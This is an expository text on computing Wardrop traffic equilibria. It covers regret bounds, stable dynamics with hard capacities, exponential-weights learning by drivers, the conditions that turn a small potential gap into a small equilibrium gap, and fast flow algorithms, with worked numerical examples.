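A weaker guarantee, about averages over time, holds even with a jump. Suppose the method takes one step a day and moves 0.2 of the traffic at each step. The traffic on road 1 soon alternates between 0.6 and 0.4, so its delay alternates between 3 hours and 1 hour. Both roads then take 2 hours on average, but the average trip takes 2.1 hours. The drivers' *regret* is their average delay minus the average delay on the best single route over the same days. Here it is 0.1 hours, although the equilibrium gap is 0.6 every day. The proof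 of the rate also bounds regret, because any fixed flow can replace x* in it. Regret therefore goes to zero as the number of steps grows and the step size shrinks to match. A driver who could foresee the alternation would still save time by switching roads every day.

If the flow never changes, regret equals the equilibrium gap divided by the total demand. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) uses this link to prove that if travellers learn the delays by experience, their steady traffic approaches a Wardrop equilibrium as they become patient and long-lived.

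### Hard capacities and queues

Nesterov and de Palma built their traffic model, *stable dynamics* (circulated in 1998, published in 2003), around an infinite jump in delay. Each road has only two parameters, a free-flow time and a capacity. Below capacity, crossing the road takes the free-flow time. At capacity, a queue can form at the entrance, and the wait can be any length. Traffic never exceeds capacity.

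Gasnikov and colleagues favour the model because planners can measure both its parameters, the free-flow time from the road's length and speed limit and the capacity from its lanes and junctions. The usual delay functions have parameters that planners can only fit to data. Gasnikov and colleagues add that these functions let more cars through a road than it can hold, whereas real drivers lose most of their time in queues at bottlenecks.

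An equilibrium of the model consists of flows and delays that meet three conditions:

- No road carries more than its capacity or takes less than its free-flow time.
- Drivers wait only at roads that are full.
- Everyone takes a quickest route, counting the waits.

A full road can have any delay from its free-flow time upwards. These delays form the subdifferential of the road's potential at capacity, above which the potential is infinite. The equilibrium flow minimises the total free-flow travel time subject to the capacities. This is a linear programme, and the waits are its dual variables (Lagrange multipliers). The wait at a road is the amount by which one more unit of capacity there would lower the minimum total.

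*Finding Equilibria in the Traffic Assignment Problem with Primal-Dual Gradient Methods* (Kubentayeva and Gasnikov, 2020) illustrates this with two parallel routes. The short one takes half an hour and has a capacity of 2000 vehicles an hour, and the long one takes an hour. If 1000 vehicles an hour set out, all take the short route and nobody waits. If 3000 set out, 2000 take the short route and 1000 the long one, and a half-hour queue makes the two routes equally slow. If exactly 2000 set out, any wait between zero and half an hour is an equilibrium, so the equilibrium delay need not be unique, whereas it is unique when delays are continuous. With a standard smooth delay function, all 3000 vehicles would take the short route, 50% more than its capacity, and the trip would take about 0.9 hours.

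The dual problem has the travel times as its unknowns. It is to maximise

Σ d_i·T_i(t) − Σ c_e·(t_e − t̄_e) over all times t_e ≥ t̄_e,

where T_i(t) is the time on the quickest route of pair i, c_e is the capacity and t̄_e is the free-flow time. Take a demand of 3000, assume that the long route has ample capacity, and let t be the time on the short one. The function is 1000 + 1000t up to t = 1 and 4000 − 2000t above it, so it peaks at t = 1 hour. Its slopes are the traffic on the short route minus its capacity, 3000 − 2000 when everyone takes it and 0 − 2000 when nobody does.

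A subgradient method for this problem raises the time of an overloaded road and lowers that of an underused one, but never below the free-flow time. This reverses the behaviour in the jump example, because the time settles near one hour while the traffic from the quickest-route search flips between 3000 and 0. The time falls twice as fast as it rises, so everyone is on the short route in two thirds of the steps, and the average traffic there is 2000, the equilibrium value. Gasnikov and colleagues prove for a general class of problems that averaging in this way, with the step sizes as weights, recovers the missing variables.

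Kubentayeva and Gasnikov solve the dual with gradient methods that adapt their steps to the function's local smoothness, and they prove that the number of steps is of order 1/ε². Each step needs a quickest-route search from every origin. The averaged flow may slightly exceed some capacities, so they mix it with a flow that is strictly below capacity. For example, mixing an average of 2100 on the short route with a flow of 1500 in the proportion five to one gives exactly 2000. Comparing the mixture's total free-flow time with the value of the dual gives a computable error bound. The Frank–Wolfe method, which was the fastest in their tests with ordinary delay functions, does not apply directly to stable dynamics, because the delay on a full road is not a function of its traffic. Nesterov's smoothing technique replaces the minimum over routes in T_i with a smooth approximation and lowers the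 number of steps to order 1/ε. The lower bound of Nemirovski and Yudin does not apply to this technique because it uses the known structure of the function.

The main weakness of the model is that no equilibrium exists when the demand does not fit through the network. Kubentayeva and Gasnikov multiplied all capacities by 2.5 in their tests on the network of Anaheim, California, to make sure that an equilibrium existed. *Primal-Dual Gradient Methods for Searching Network Equilibria in Combined Models* (2023) applies the model to Moscow, where peak-hour demand usually does not fit, so it halves the number of trips. Even then, some roads take several hundred times their free-flow time, because certain zones connect to the rest of the city only through low-capacity roads.

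Stable dynamics is also a limit of the ordinary model. Gasnikov and colleagues take delay functions that rise to infinity as the traffic approaches capacity, and make the rise ever more abrupt. In the limit, the dual problem of the ordinary model becomes the one above.

Gasnikov and colleagues retell a simple example of Braess's paradox from Nesterov and de Palma. Each hour, 1500 vehicles travel from junction 1 to junction 3 and another 1500 from junction 2 to junction 3. The direct road from 1 to 3 takes 60 minutes, the road from 1 to 2 takes 15 and the road from 2 to 3 takes 30, and each can carry 2000 vehicles an hour. At equilibrium, 500 drivers an hour from junction 1 go through junction 2 and fill the road from 2 to 3, where a 15-minute queue forms. Their trip takes 60 minutes, the same as the direct road, and the drivers from junction 2 need 45 minutes. If the city closes the road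 from 1 to 2, the queue disappears, the drivers from junction 2 save 15 minutes and nobody loses any time. A toll worth 15 minutes on the road from 2 to 3 would also remove the queue, without changing anyone's route, provided that drivers value money and time as assumed and that the road can run exactly at capacity without a queue.

### Drivers who shift by exponential weights

Subgradient methods can also describe how drivers learn. Suppose each day the drivers of an origin-destination pair multiply the share of every route by e^(−γ·delay), where γ is a learning rate, and then rescale the shares to add up to one. This rule, called exponential weights or Hedge, is a subgradient method with a non-Euclidean measure of distance.

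The projected subgradient method moves from f to the feasible flow h that minimises v·h + |h − f|²/(2s), where v is the vector of current delays. *Mirror descent* replaces the squared distance with another measure, and *Differential Privacy of Populations in Routing Games* (2016) writes the drivers' update in this general form. For exponential weights, the measure is the relative entropy, the sum of h_P·ln(h_P/f_P) over all routes P, divided by γ. At the minimum, the delay on P plus (1/γ)·ln(h_P/f_P) is the same for all routes of a pair, so h_P is proportional to f_P·e^(−γ·delay). Because the delays are a subgradient of Φ, the drivers' update is mirror descent on Φ.

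Li, Wang and Nie (2023), in *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational*, propose the same rule as a model of imperfect drivers, who add up the delays they have had on each route and favour routes with a low total. They run it on three roads with delays x, x + 1 and x + 2.25 and a demand of 3. After 12 days, two thirds of the drivers are on the first road, one third on the second and almost nobody on the third, which is the Wardrop equilibrium. In most earlier models, drivers compare average past delays instead of totals. Two roads with equal delays then end up with equal averages, which cannot explain why twice as many drivers choose one road as the other. Totals can explain it because they preserve the differences from the first days and so can differ permanently.

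Li and colleagues prove convergence from any starting point for delay functions with continuous second derivatives. When a delay jumps, the method fails to converge with a constant learning rate. In the example, if γ = 0.5 and road 1 starts with 0.7 of the traffic, its next two shares are 0.586 and 0.462, and its share alternates between these two values from then on.

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that, for two equal roads whose delay is the p-th power of their traffic, the even split is stable if a < 2^(p+1)/p, where a is the learning rate scaled to the size of the demand. The slope of the delay at the even split is p/2^(p−1), so the condition is that a times the slope is below 4. Drivers therefore have to learn more slowly when the delay is steeper, and at a jump no constant rate is slow enough.

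Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2014), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, prove that with Lipschitz delays the flow itself converges if the learning rate decreases at a suitable pace. For a wider class of rules with vanishing regret, they prove only that the average flow converges. They also cite a result by Blum and colleagues that drivers with vanishing regret are near equilibrium on all but a small fraction of days. How fast this happens depends on the steepest slope of the delays. In the jump example the equilibrium gap never falls below 1/2, so no day is near equilibrium. In continuous time, exponential weights become the replicator dynamics of evolutionary biology. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas prove that almost every path of these dynamics converges to a single Wardrop equilibrium, even when there are many.

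The best known rates are for the potential gap. Vu, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos (2022), in *Routing in an Uncertain World*, study a navigation service that recommends routes and observes the resulting delays. They assume that delays are nondecreasing, bounded and Lipschitz. After T rounds of exponential weights, the average flow has a potential gap of order √(log P)/√T, where P is the number of routes. P can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but the bound grows only with the square root of its logarithm. The bound also depends on the largest possible delay, but not on a Lipschitz constant.

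The Lipschitz condition allows a much faster method. If every delay function is L-Lipschitz, moving one unit of traffic to another route changes the delay on any route by at most L times the number of roads on the longest route. The slope of Φ therefore changes gradually, and an accelerated version of exponential weights reaches a potential gap of order log P/T². This version needs L to set its step size. Vu and colleagues' adaptive method works without L and reaches a gap of order (log P)^1.5/T². For linear delays like those in the previous section, the equilibrium gap shrinks like the square root of the potential gap, so it is of order 1/T.

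These fast rates hold only if the delay functions stay the same from round to round. When weather or accidents change the delays at random, the accelerated method does not converge. The adaptive method still converges, with an expected potential gap of order (log P)^1.5/√T. No method can improve on the factor 1/√T in general.

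## A network with polynomial delays: from a near-minimum to a near-equilibrium

One unit of traffic again chooses between two roads. Road 1 takes x + x² hours when x units use it, and road 2 takes 1 + y hours when y units use it. At equilibrium x + x² = 2 − x, so x is the irrational number √3 − 1, or about 0.732.

Bhaskar and colleagues prove that for networks with such delays an algorithm can compute an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the input and in log(1/ε). The size of the input is the number of digits needed to write down the network, the demands and the delay functions. Since ε enters only through its logarithm, the work grows with the number of correct digits and not with 1/ε. The projected subgradient method is much slower in this respect, because every further digit in the potential can cost a hundred times as many steps. (The proof dates from 2014, and Bhaskar and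 colleagues published the journal version in 2019.)

The computed ε-equilibrium is also acyclic, meaning that no pair's traffic runs round a loop. If some of a pair's traffic runs round a loop, we can subtract the smallest of that pair's flows on the loop from its flow on every road in the loop. The demands are still met, and Φ does not rise because delays are never negative. We can therefore assume from the start that the computed flow is acyclic, so no road carries more than the total demand D.

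The harder part is getting from a small potential gap to a small equilibrium gap. If a road's delay jumps, no potential gap, however small, guarantees a small equilibrium gap. Polynomial delays have no jumps, and under one further condition they have no flat stretches either.

### Three conditions on the delays

Bhaskar and colleagues assume that every delay function l meets three conditions with the same constant K:

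- *Inverse-K-continuity:* if (x − y)(l(x) − l(y)) ≤ ε²/K, then |x − y| ≤ ε.
- *K-Lipschitz:* as before, but only for traffic between 0 and D.
- *Growth bound:* l(2x) ≤ K·l(x).

The growth bound excludes delays that rise exponentially. The proof below does not need it.

Inverse-continuity is easier to read in another form. Choose ε so that the premise holds with equality, which means ε² = K(x − y)(l(x) − l(y)). The conclusion then becomes

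(x − y)(l(x) − l(y)) ≥ (x − y)²/K.

Dividing by |x − y| gives |l(x) − l(y)| ≥ |x − y|/K, so the delay changes by at least 1/K times the change in traffic. If l is smooth, its slope is therefore never below 1/K. The inverse of l, which gives the traffic for a known delay, is K-Lipschitz, so a planner who knows the delay to within one minute knows the traffic to within K units.

For polynomials, Bhaskar and colleagues take delays of the form a₀ + a₁x + … + a_r·x^r with all coefficients between 0 and U, each a multiple of 1/U, and a₁ > 0. Their Lemma 2.3 states that the three conditions then hold with

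K = max{U, 2^r, rU·D^(r−1)}.

Each entry corresponds to one condition. The slope is never below a₁, which is at least 1/U, so the delay is inverse-U-continuous. Doubling x multiplies each term by at most 2^r. The last entry is meant as an upper bound on the slope, but it is a little too small for a polynomial with several terms. For example, the delay 10x + 10x² has slope 30 at x = 1, while the formula with U = 10 and D = 1 gives K = 20. Replacing the last entry by r(r + 1)/2 · U · max{1, D^(r−1)} repairs the lemma. The main result is unaffected, because the running time depends on K only through its number of digits.

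The condition a₁ > 0 cannot be dropped. The delay x² has slope zero at x = 0, and the product in the inequality above, taken between 0 and x, is x³. This is less than x²/K whenever 0 < x < 1/K, so no K is large enough for this road. The delay x + x² has a slope between 1 and 3 for x between 0 and 1, so it is inverse-1-continuous and 3-Lipschitz, and the formula gives K = 4.

### From the potential gap to the equilibrium gap

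Let f̂ be the equilibrium, let m be the number of edges, and set δ = ε/(4mK). In the proof of Lemma 3.4, the algorithm minimises Φ until it has a flow g whose potential gap is at most

η = min{εD/2, δ²/(2K²)}.

The proof shows that g is close to f̂ on every road, then that the delays are close, and finally that the equilibrium gap is at most εD.

It begins with the subgradient inequality at f̂, which gives

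Σ l_e(f̂_e)(g_e − f̂_e) ≤ Φ(g) − Φ(f̂) ≤ η.

With delays fixed at their values under f̂, the drivers in g therefore take at most η longer in total than the drivers in f̂, who all use quickest routes.

Suppose for the moment that a similar inequality holds at the delays of g, namely

Σ l_e(g_e)(g_e − f̂_e) ≤ δ²/K.

By the variational inequality, Σ l_e(f̂_e)(f̂_e − g_e) ≤ 0. Adding the two gives

Σ (g_e − f̂_e)(l_e(g_e) − l_e(f̂_e)) ≤ δ²/K.

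No term in this sum is negative, because more traffic never lowers a delay. Each term is therefore at most δ²/K, and by inverse-continuity g_e and f̂_e differ by at most δ on every road.

By the Lipschitz condition, the delay on each road then differs by at most Kδ between the two flows. A route has at most m roads, so its delay differs by at most mKδ, which is ε/4. The delay on each pair's quickest route also differs by at most ε/4.

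Now compare what the drivers in g experience with what they could have. Their total delay is at most (ε/4)·D more than it would be at the delays of f̂. At the delays of f̂, it is at most η more than if everyone had the quickest route. Those quickest routes are themselves at most ε/4 slower than the quickest routes at the delays of g. In total,

Σ g_e·l_e(g_e) ≤ Σ d_i·D_i(g) + (ε/2)·D + η,

and since η ≤ εD/2, the equilibrium gap is at most εD.

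The number of digits in 1/η is proportional to the number of digits in m, K and 1/ε, up to a constant. Standard convex optimisation methods can reach a potential gap of η in time polynomial in the input size and the number of digits in 1/η, so the whole computation takes polynomial time.

### The delays of the wrong flow

The only delicate step in the proof is the inequality we assumed. A small potential gap gives an upper bound on Σ l_e(f̂_e)(g_e − f̂_e), which uses the delays of f̂, but we need an upper bound on Σ l_e(g_e)(g_e − f̂_e), which uses the delays of g. Convexity does not give this bound, since the subgradient inequality at g gives only the lower bound Σ l_e(g_e)(g_e − f̂_e) ≥ Φ(g) − Φ(f̂).

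Bhaskar and colleagues get the bound from the particular algorithm they use, the *ellipsoid method*. It starts with an ellipsoid that contains all feasible flows. If the centre is infeasible, the method cuts the ellipsoid along a constraint that the centre violates. If the centre is a feasible flow, the method fixes the delays at their values there and cuts along the plane through the centre on which the total delay is constant. By the subgradient inequality, every flow on the side with higher total delay has a potential at least as high as the centre's, so the method can discard that side. It then encloses the remaining half in a new, smaller ellipsoid and repeats.

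Consider a tiny copy of the set of feasible flows, shrunk towards f̂ until all its points are within a distance ω of f̂ on every road. Once the ellipsoid has less volume than this copy, some cut must have removed part of the copy. If the cut did not remove f̂ itself, its plane passes through a flow h in the copy. Let g be the centre that produced the cut. Since h lies on the plane, Σ l_e(g_e)(h_e − g_e) = 0, and so

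Σ l_e(g_e)(g_e − f̂_e) = Σ l_e(g_e)(h_e − f̂_e) ≤ ω·m·(largest delay).

If the cut did remove f̂, the sum on the left is at most zero. Bhaskar and colleagues choose ω = η/(mKD), which makes the right side at most η, the bound the proof needs, as long as no delay exceeds KD. Roads that take a long time even when empty need a smaller ω.

The argument applies to the centre that generated the cut, which need not be the centre with the lowest potential. An algorithm can therefore compute the equilibrium gap of every feasible centre and keep the one with the smallest gap.

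A planner is unlikely to use the ellipsoid method, however. With n variables, each step is only guaranteed to reduce the volume by a factor of e^(−1/(2n)), so making the ellipsoid ten times narrower in every direction can take 2n²·ln 10 steps. The Sioux Falls network has 76 roads and 24 origins, so even if we merge all the pairs that share an origin, there are 24 × 76 = 1824 variables, and each tenfold narrowing can take about 15 million steps. A proof that depended on this method would not cover the solvers that people use.

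### A route that works for any solver

Inverse-continuity supplies the missing bound directly. Take one road and let F_e be the integral of its delay, so that F_e(g_e) is its term in the potential. Then

F_e(g_e) − F_e(f̂_e) − l_e(f̂_e)(g_e − f̂_e) = ∫ (l_e(x) − l_e(f̂_e)) dx, taken from x = f̂_e to x = g_e.

The integrand is at least (x − f̂_e)/K in size and has the right sign, so the integral is at least (g_e − f̂_e)²/(2K). Sum over the roads. The terms l_e(f̂_e)(g_e − f̂_e) add up to at least zero by the variational inequality, which leaves

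Φ(g) − Φ(f̂) ≥ Σ (g_e − f̂_e)²/(2K).

A function that rises at least quadratically away from every tangent in this way is called *strongly convex*. The inequality holds however an algorithm found g. If the potential gap is at most δ²/(2K), then g is within δ of f̂ on every road, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The gap can also be K times as large as before.

Φ is strongly convex only in the edge flows, so a small potential gap does not pin down the path flows.

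The bound can be improved further by keeping track of where the equilibrium gap comes from. Li, Chen and Jin (2026), in *Certified benefit intervals for network changes under user equilibrium*, split the equilibrium gap of a feasible flow g into three parts, none of which can be negative:

- M = Σ l_e(f̂_e)(g_e − f̂_e), the extra time that the routes in g take at the equilibrium delays.
- E = Σ (g_e − f̂_e)(l_e(g_e) − l_e(f̂_e)), which is of second order in the error of the flow.
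- N = Σ l_e(g_e)·f̂_e − Σ d_i·D_i(g), the gap that the equilibrium flow itself would have at the delays of g.

In the linear two-road example, t is the excess traffic on road 1. Here M = 0, and the two parts of the gap found earlier are E = 3t² and N = 2t. When t is small, N makes up nearly all of the gap.

Let L be the Lipschitz constant, let K now stand only for inverse-continuity, and let h be the number of roads on the longest route. If the potential gap is p, strong convexity and the subgradient inequality together give Σ (g_e − f̂_e)² ≤ 2K(p − M). Since E is at most L times this sum, M + E is at most 2KL·p. For N, the delay on any route changes by at most L times the sum of the errors on its roads, which is at most L·√h·√(2Kp). This can make a route that was quickest slower and an alternative quicker, so it counts twice for each driver. Altogether,

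equilibrium gap ≤ 2KL·p + 2DL·√(2hKp).

For small p the square root dominates, and a potential gap of about ε²/(8hKL²) is enough for an ε-equilibrium. The published proof requires a gap of ε²/(32m²K⁴), with a single K for both the Lipschitz constant and the constant of inverse-continuity. This is stricter, and it also depends on the units. The Lipschitz constant is a time per unit of traffic and the constant of inverse-continuity is traffic per unit of time, so measuring traffic in thousands of vehicles instead of vehicles makes the first larger and the second smaller.

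### How small the potential gap has to be

Let ε = 0.01 hours and the demand be 1, and consider first the pair of roads with linear delays 2x and 1 + y, for which U = 2, r = 1 and K = 2. With m = 2, the proof sets δ = 0.01/16 = 0.000625 and requires a potential gap of δ²/8, about 5·10⁻⁸.

By the earlier formulas for this example, the equilibrium gap, 2t + 3t², reaches 0.01 at t = 0.00496, where the potential gap, 1.5t², is 3.7·10⁻⁵. When road 1 has too little traffic, the equilibrium gap is smaller for the same potential gap. The exact requirement is therefore a potential gap of at most 3.7·10⁻⁵, whether road 1 has too much traffic or too little. The second column of the table gives the same figures for the polynomial pair from the beginning of this section.

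| Potential gap that guarantees ε = 0.01 | Delays 2x and 1 + y | Delays x + x² and 1 + y |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma 3.4 as published | 4.9·10⁻⁸ | 3.1·10⁻⁹ |
| The same proof with strong convexity | 9.8·10⁻⁸ | 1.2·10⁻⁸ |
| Separate constants and the three-part split | 3.1·10⁻⁶ | 1.4·10⁻⁶ |
| Exact requirement | 3.7·10⁻⁵ | 2.7·10⁻⁵ |

The published proof requires a gap about 750 times smaller than necessary for the linear pair and almost 9000 times smaller for the polynomial one. This adds only three or four digits, which matters little for an algorithm whose work grows with the number of digits. A subgradient method's step count grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a factor of 750 means more than half a million times as many steps.

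On larger networks the published figure can be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to resolve. With 76 roads and K = 1000, the lemma requires a potential gap of about 5·10⁻²², while standard floating-point numbers carry about 16 digits. A solver can instead compute the equilibrium gap every few steps and stop once it is below εD. The lemma guarantees that this will happen in polynomial time, and the program does not need the constant η.

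### How far the flows can be from equilibrium

Suppose a solver has stopped with an equilibrium gap of at most εD. Lemma 3.5 of Bhaskar and colleagues states that on every road

|g_e − f̂_e| ≤ √(KεD).

The proof needs no potential. By definition, Σ l_e(g_e)·g_e ≤ Σ d_i·D_i(g) + εD. The flow f̂ cannot do better than quickest routes at the delays of g, so Σ l_e(g_e)·f̂_e ≥ Σ d_i·D_i(g). Subtracting gives Σ l_e(g_e)(g_e − f̂_e) ≤ εD. This is the inequality at the delays of g that was so hard to get from the potential gap, and a bound on the equilibrium gap yields it at once. Adding the variational inequality as before gives

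Σ (g_e − f̂_e)(l_e(g_e) − l_e(f̂_e)) ≤ εD.

Each term is at most εD, so the lemma follows from inverse-continuity. Summing the terms gives the slightly stronger result that the squared errors on all roads add up to at most KεD. According to Li, Chen and Jin, bounds of this kind on the squared distance to the solution go back at least to Pang's 1987 work on variational inequalities.

For the linear pair with K = 2 and ε = 0.01, the lemma allows an error of 0.14 on each road. The actual error is at most 0.0097, reached when road 1 carries too little traffic. The bound is loose here because it comes from E alone, and nearly all of the gap is N.

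The square root is still unavoidable. Suppose the roads have delays x and 1 + y, again with a demand of 1. At equilibrium everyone is on road 1, which takes 1 hour, and the empty road 2 would also take 1 hour. If z units move to road 2, the delays become 1 − z and 1 + z. The z drivers on road 2 each take 2z hours longer than they would on road 1, so the equilibrium gap is 2z². With ε = 0.01 this allows z = 0.07. Then 7% of the drivers are on a road that should be empty and the delay on the other road is 7% too low, but the average loss is only 0.01 hours. The squared errors in the delays add up to 2z², which equals KεD because K = 1, so the stronger form of the lemma holds with equality.

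In this example N is zero, and the equilibrium gap is twice the potential gap. A near-minimum of Φ therefore implies a small equilibrium gap more directly than in the linear pair. But the flows are much less accurate for the same equilibrium gap, because a used road and an empty one are tied in delay at equilibrium. Li, Chen and Jin use a similar network, with a constant delay on the second road, to show that the error in the estimated total delay can be proportional to the square root of the gap. They also note that for linear delays the error is proportional to the gap itself when there are no such ties, and that ties are common in traffic networks.

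Without inverse-continuity, Lemma 3.5 fails, though a small potential gap can still guarantee a small equilibrium gap, as the next case, Pigou's network, illustrates.

### Delays that allow an exact answer

With linear delays, an algorithm can find the equilibrium exactly, because Φ is then a quadratic function.

Klimm and Warode compute exact equilibria for all levels of demand at once. Let π_v be the time of the quickest trip from the origin to junction v. On a used road from v to w, the delay is π_w − π_v, so the traffic is the inverse delay function evaluated at π_w − π_v. For a delay ax + b, the inverse has slope 1/a, which they call the road's conductivity because the equations match those of an electrical circuit with voltages π_v. Inverse-K-continuity means that no road has a conductivity above K.

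Their algorithm raises the demand from zero. The flows change linearly until a road comes into use or reaches a traffic level at which its delay function changes slope. One conductivity then changes, and the algorithm updates the equations and continues. In the linear pair, all traffic uses road 1 up to a demand of 1/2. After that, a third of every additional unit takes road 1 and two thirds take road 2, so road 1 carries 2/3 at a demand of 1. On a network with n junctions and one origin-destination pair, the running time is of order n^2.4 plus n² for every point at which the flows change direction. There can be exponentially many such points, so the full curve can be too long to write down even though the equilibrium at any single demand is easy to compute.

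The method works for any piecewise linear delay. Griesbach, Harks and colleagues (2025), in *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks*, obtain a similar result when drivers also pay a price for their emissions. They compute the exact equilibrium as a function of the price, and this function can again have exponentially many pieces. The lowest price that keeps emissions within a budget can still be found in polynomial time by binary search, because total emissions never rise as the price increases and a lower bound on the length of each piece determines when to stop.

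We can also replace curved delays with piecewise linear ones. If the approximation is within ρ of the true delay on every road, then at the exact equilibrium of the approximate network, every used route is within 2hρ of the quickest under the true delays. This bounds the loss on the worst used route, which a near-minimum of Φ does not. For the road with delay x + x², ten linear pieces between 0 and 1 keep the error within 0.0025. The approximate equilibrium puts 128/175 of the traffic on road 1, about 0.7314 compared with 0.7321 at the true equilibrium, and the true delays of the two roads then differ by 0.0022 hours.

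The drawback is that high accuracy requires many pieces. Doubling the number of pieces reduces the error only to a quarter, so each further correct digit needs about three times as many, and the input to the exact algorithm grows like 1/√ε. Direct minimisation of Φ is better when the required accuracy is high, because the computation it needs grows with log(1/ε).

Polynomial-time algorithms can take longer when the numbers in the input have more digits. An algorithm is *strongly polynomial* if its number of arithmetic operations depends only on the size of the network. *Strongly polynomial algorithm for a class of minimum-cost flow problems* (2011) gives such an algorithm for certain flow problems with a separate convex cost on each edge. It identifies quadratic costs, which correspond to linear delays, as the only polynomial costs of degree two or more for which one could hope to find a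 strongly polynomial algorithm.

### The fastest known algorithms

The best theoretical running times come from research on *minimum-cost flow*, the problem of sending goods through a network with capacities at the lowest total cost. Chen, Kyng and colleagues solve it in time m^(1+o(1)) in *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (2022), where o(1) goes to zero as the network grows. Just reading the network takes time of order m. The same method minimises any sum of convex functions of the individual edge flows to high accuracy, which includes Φ when all traffic starts from a single origin, with any number of destinations.

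The algorithm builds the flow by repeatedly sending a little flow round a loop. A loop may cross some roads against their direction, which means reducing the flow on them, so it moves traffic from one route to another. The algorithm picks a loop on which the cost falls quickly relative to the loop's length, with lengths chosen to keep the flow away from the capacities. When the cost is Φ, its rate of change round a loop is the difference in delay between the two routes. The hard part is finding a good loop in much less time than it takes to look at the whole network, which the algorithm does with a data structure that it updates as the flow changes.

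*A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles* (Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues, 2026) replaces much of this machinery with a data structure that tracks distances in a changing network. For linear costs, its running time is m times e^(O(log^(20/21) m · log log m)). Even if the hidden constant were 1, the second factor would exceed m for any real road network, so the bound describes growth at astronomical sizes and does not predict running times. Practical solvers for minimum-cost flow relied on older ideas until *A Practical Combinatorial Interior Point Method for Minimum-Cost Flow* (2026) gave the first practical implementation of the almost-linear approach.

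Traffic from many origins is harder, because flows from different origins share the roads but cannot replace one another. Chen and Ye (2023), in *High-Accuracy Multicommodity Flows via Iterative Refinement*, handle k kinds of flow in time m^(1+o(1))·k²·log(1/ε). At each stage they approximate the cost by one that separates into k problems with one kind of flow each, and solve those with the algorithm of Chen and colleagues. Their result does not cover Φ, because it requires two-way roads and a road cost that depends on the sum of the q-th powers of the individual flows for some q above 1, whereas a delay depends on the plain sum.

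There is some evidence that this obstacle is real. *Two-Commodity Flow is Equivalent to Linear Programming under Nearly-Linear Time Reductions* (Ding, Kyng and Zhang, 2022) shows how to rewrite any linear programme as a flow problem with only two kinds of flow. A much faster high-accuracy algorithm for such flows would therefore speed up linear programming in general. These flow problems have hard capacities and linear costs, so the result does not rule out a fast algorithm for smooth delays. But a delay that is a high power of the traffic comes close to a hard capacity, and in Lemma 2.3 K grows exponentially with the degree r.

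Traffic engineers use other methods, which Boyles and colleagues sort into three families by the information they store. Link-based methods such as Frank–Wolfe store only the traffic on each road, and path-based methods store the traffic on each route. Bush-based methods store, for each origin, the set of roads that its drivers use, called a *bush*, which contains no loops. A typical bush-based method, Dial's Algorithm B of 2006, repeatedly finds the quickest and the slowest used route to a junction within the bush and moves traffic from the slowest to the quickest until they take equally long. It then adds roads that would shorten trips and drops empty ones. Li, Chen and Jin use a bush-based solver on regional networks with up to 2.3 million origin-destination pairs. They check the equilibrium gap as the solver runs instead of relying on an advance bound on the number of steps.

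All of these algorithms need a convex potential, or at least benefit from one. Suppose instead that groups of drivers have different delays on the same road, for example because lorries climb a hill more slowly than cars. *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2018) proves that computing a Wardrop equilibrium is then PPAD-hard, even when every delay is linear. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Griesbach and colleagues prove the same for linear delays on parallel roads when the delay on one road may depend on the traffic on the others.

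## Pigou's network: a road that never slows down

One unit of traffic travels from A to B. Road 1 takes x hours when it carries x units, and road 2 takes 1 hour however many drivers use it. Economists call this Pigou's network, after Arthur Pigou, who discussed this kind of choice between roads in 1920.

At equilibrium everyone uses road 1, which then takes 1 hour, the same as the empty road 2. If z units use road 2 instead, road 1 takes 1 − z hours, and each driver on road 2 would save z hours by switching. The equilibrium gap is therefore z². The potential is (1 − z)²/2 + z = 1/2 + z²/2, so the potential gap is z²/2.

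Road 2 is not inverse-continuous at all, because its delay is the same at every level of traffic. The proof in the previous section used the potential gap to bound the flows and then the flows to bound the delays, and the first step needs inverse-continuity on every road. In Pigou's network the equilibrium gap is still only twice the potential gap, and the delays can be bounded without first bounding the flows.

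### Accurate delays without accurate flows

Let f̂ be an equilibrium, let g be a feasible flow with potential gap p, and suppose that every delay function is K-Lipschitz. For one road, let Δ_e be its delay under g minus its delay under f̂. As in the previous section, the road's term in Φ exceeds its tangent at f̂_e by

∫ |l_e(x) − l_e(f̂_e)| dx, taken over the interval between f̂_e and g_e.

The integrand equals |Δ_e| at the end g_e. As x moves back towards f̂_e, the integrand falls by at most K per unit of traffic, so the region under its graph contains a triangle of height |Δ_e| and base |Δ_e|/K. The area of that triangle is Δ_e²/(2K). Now sum over the roads. The tangent terms add up to at least zero by the variational inequality, which leaves

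Σ Δ_e² ≤ 2K·p.

Each road's delay is therefore within √(2Kp) of its equilibrium value, but the proof does not bound the distance between g_e and f̂_e. When p = 0, the inequality implies that all equilibria have the same delays, which Wang and colleagues prove for any continuous delays. The Lipschitz assumption also gives a rate at which the delays converge to their equilibrium values as Φ approaches its minimum.

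The bound is exact in Pigou's network, where K = 1 and the delay on road 1 is off by z = √(2p). It is also exact on the road with the steep climb in the jump example. With K = 2000 and a potential gap of 0.00025, the bound there is √(2 · 2000 · 0.00025) = 1 hour, and the road takes 3 hours instead of 2.

### From the delays to the equilibrium gap

The rest of the argument is the same as in the previous section, with a different bound on the change in a route's travel time. A route has at most h roads, and h numbers whose squares add up to at most 2Kp have a sum of at most √(2hKp). This change counts twice for each driver, so

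equilibrium gap ≤ p + 2D·√(2hKp).

A potential gap of about ε²/(8hK) is thus enough for an ε-equilibrium, assuming only the Lipschitz condition. The best bound in the previous section also assumed inverse-continuity, with a constant K′, and required a gap of at most ε²/(8hK′K²). Slopes lie between 1/K′ and K, so K′K is at least 1 and the new requirement is never stricter. For ε = 0.01, the allowed gap rises from 3.1·10⁻⁶ to 6.2·10⁻⁶ for the linear pair and from 1.4·10⁻⁶ to 4.2·10⁻⁶ for the polynomial pair.

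Bhaskar and colleagues assume a₁ > 0 in their polynomials to get inverse-continuity. Computing an ε-equilibrium does not require this assumption, so the same kind of algorithm also works for a road with delay x² or a constant delay.

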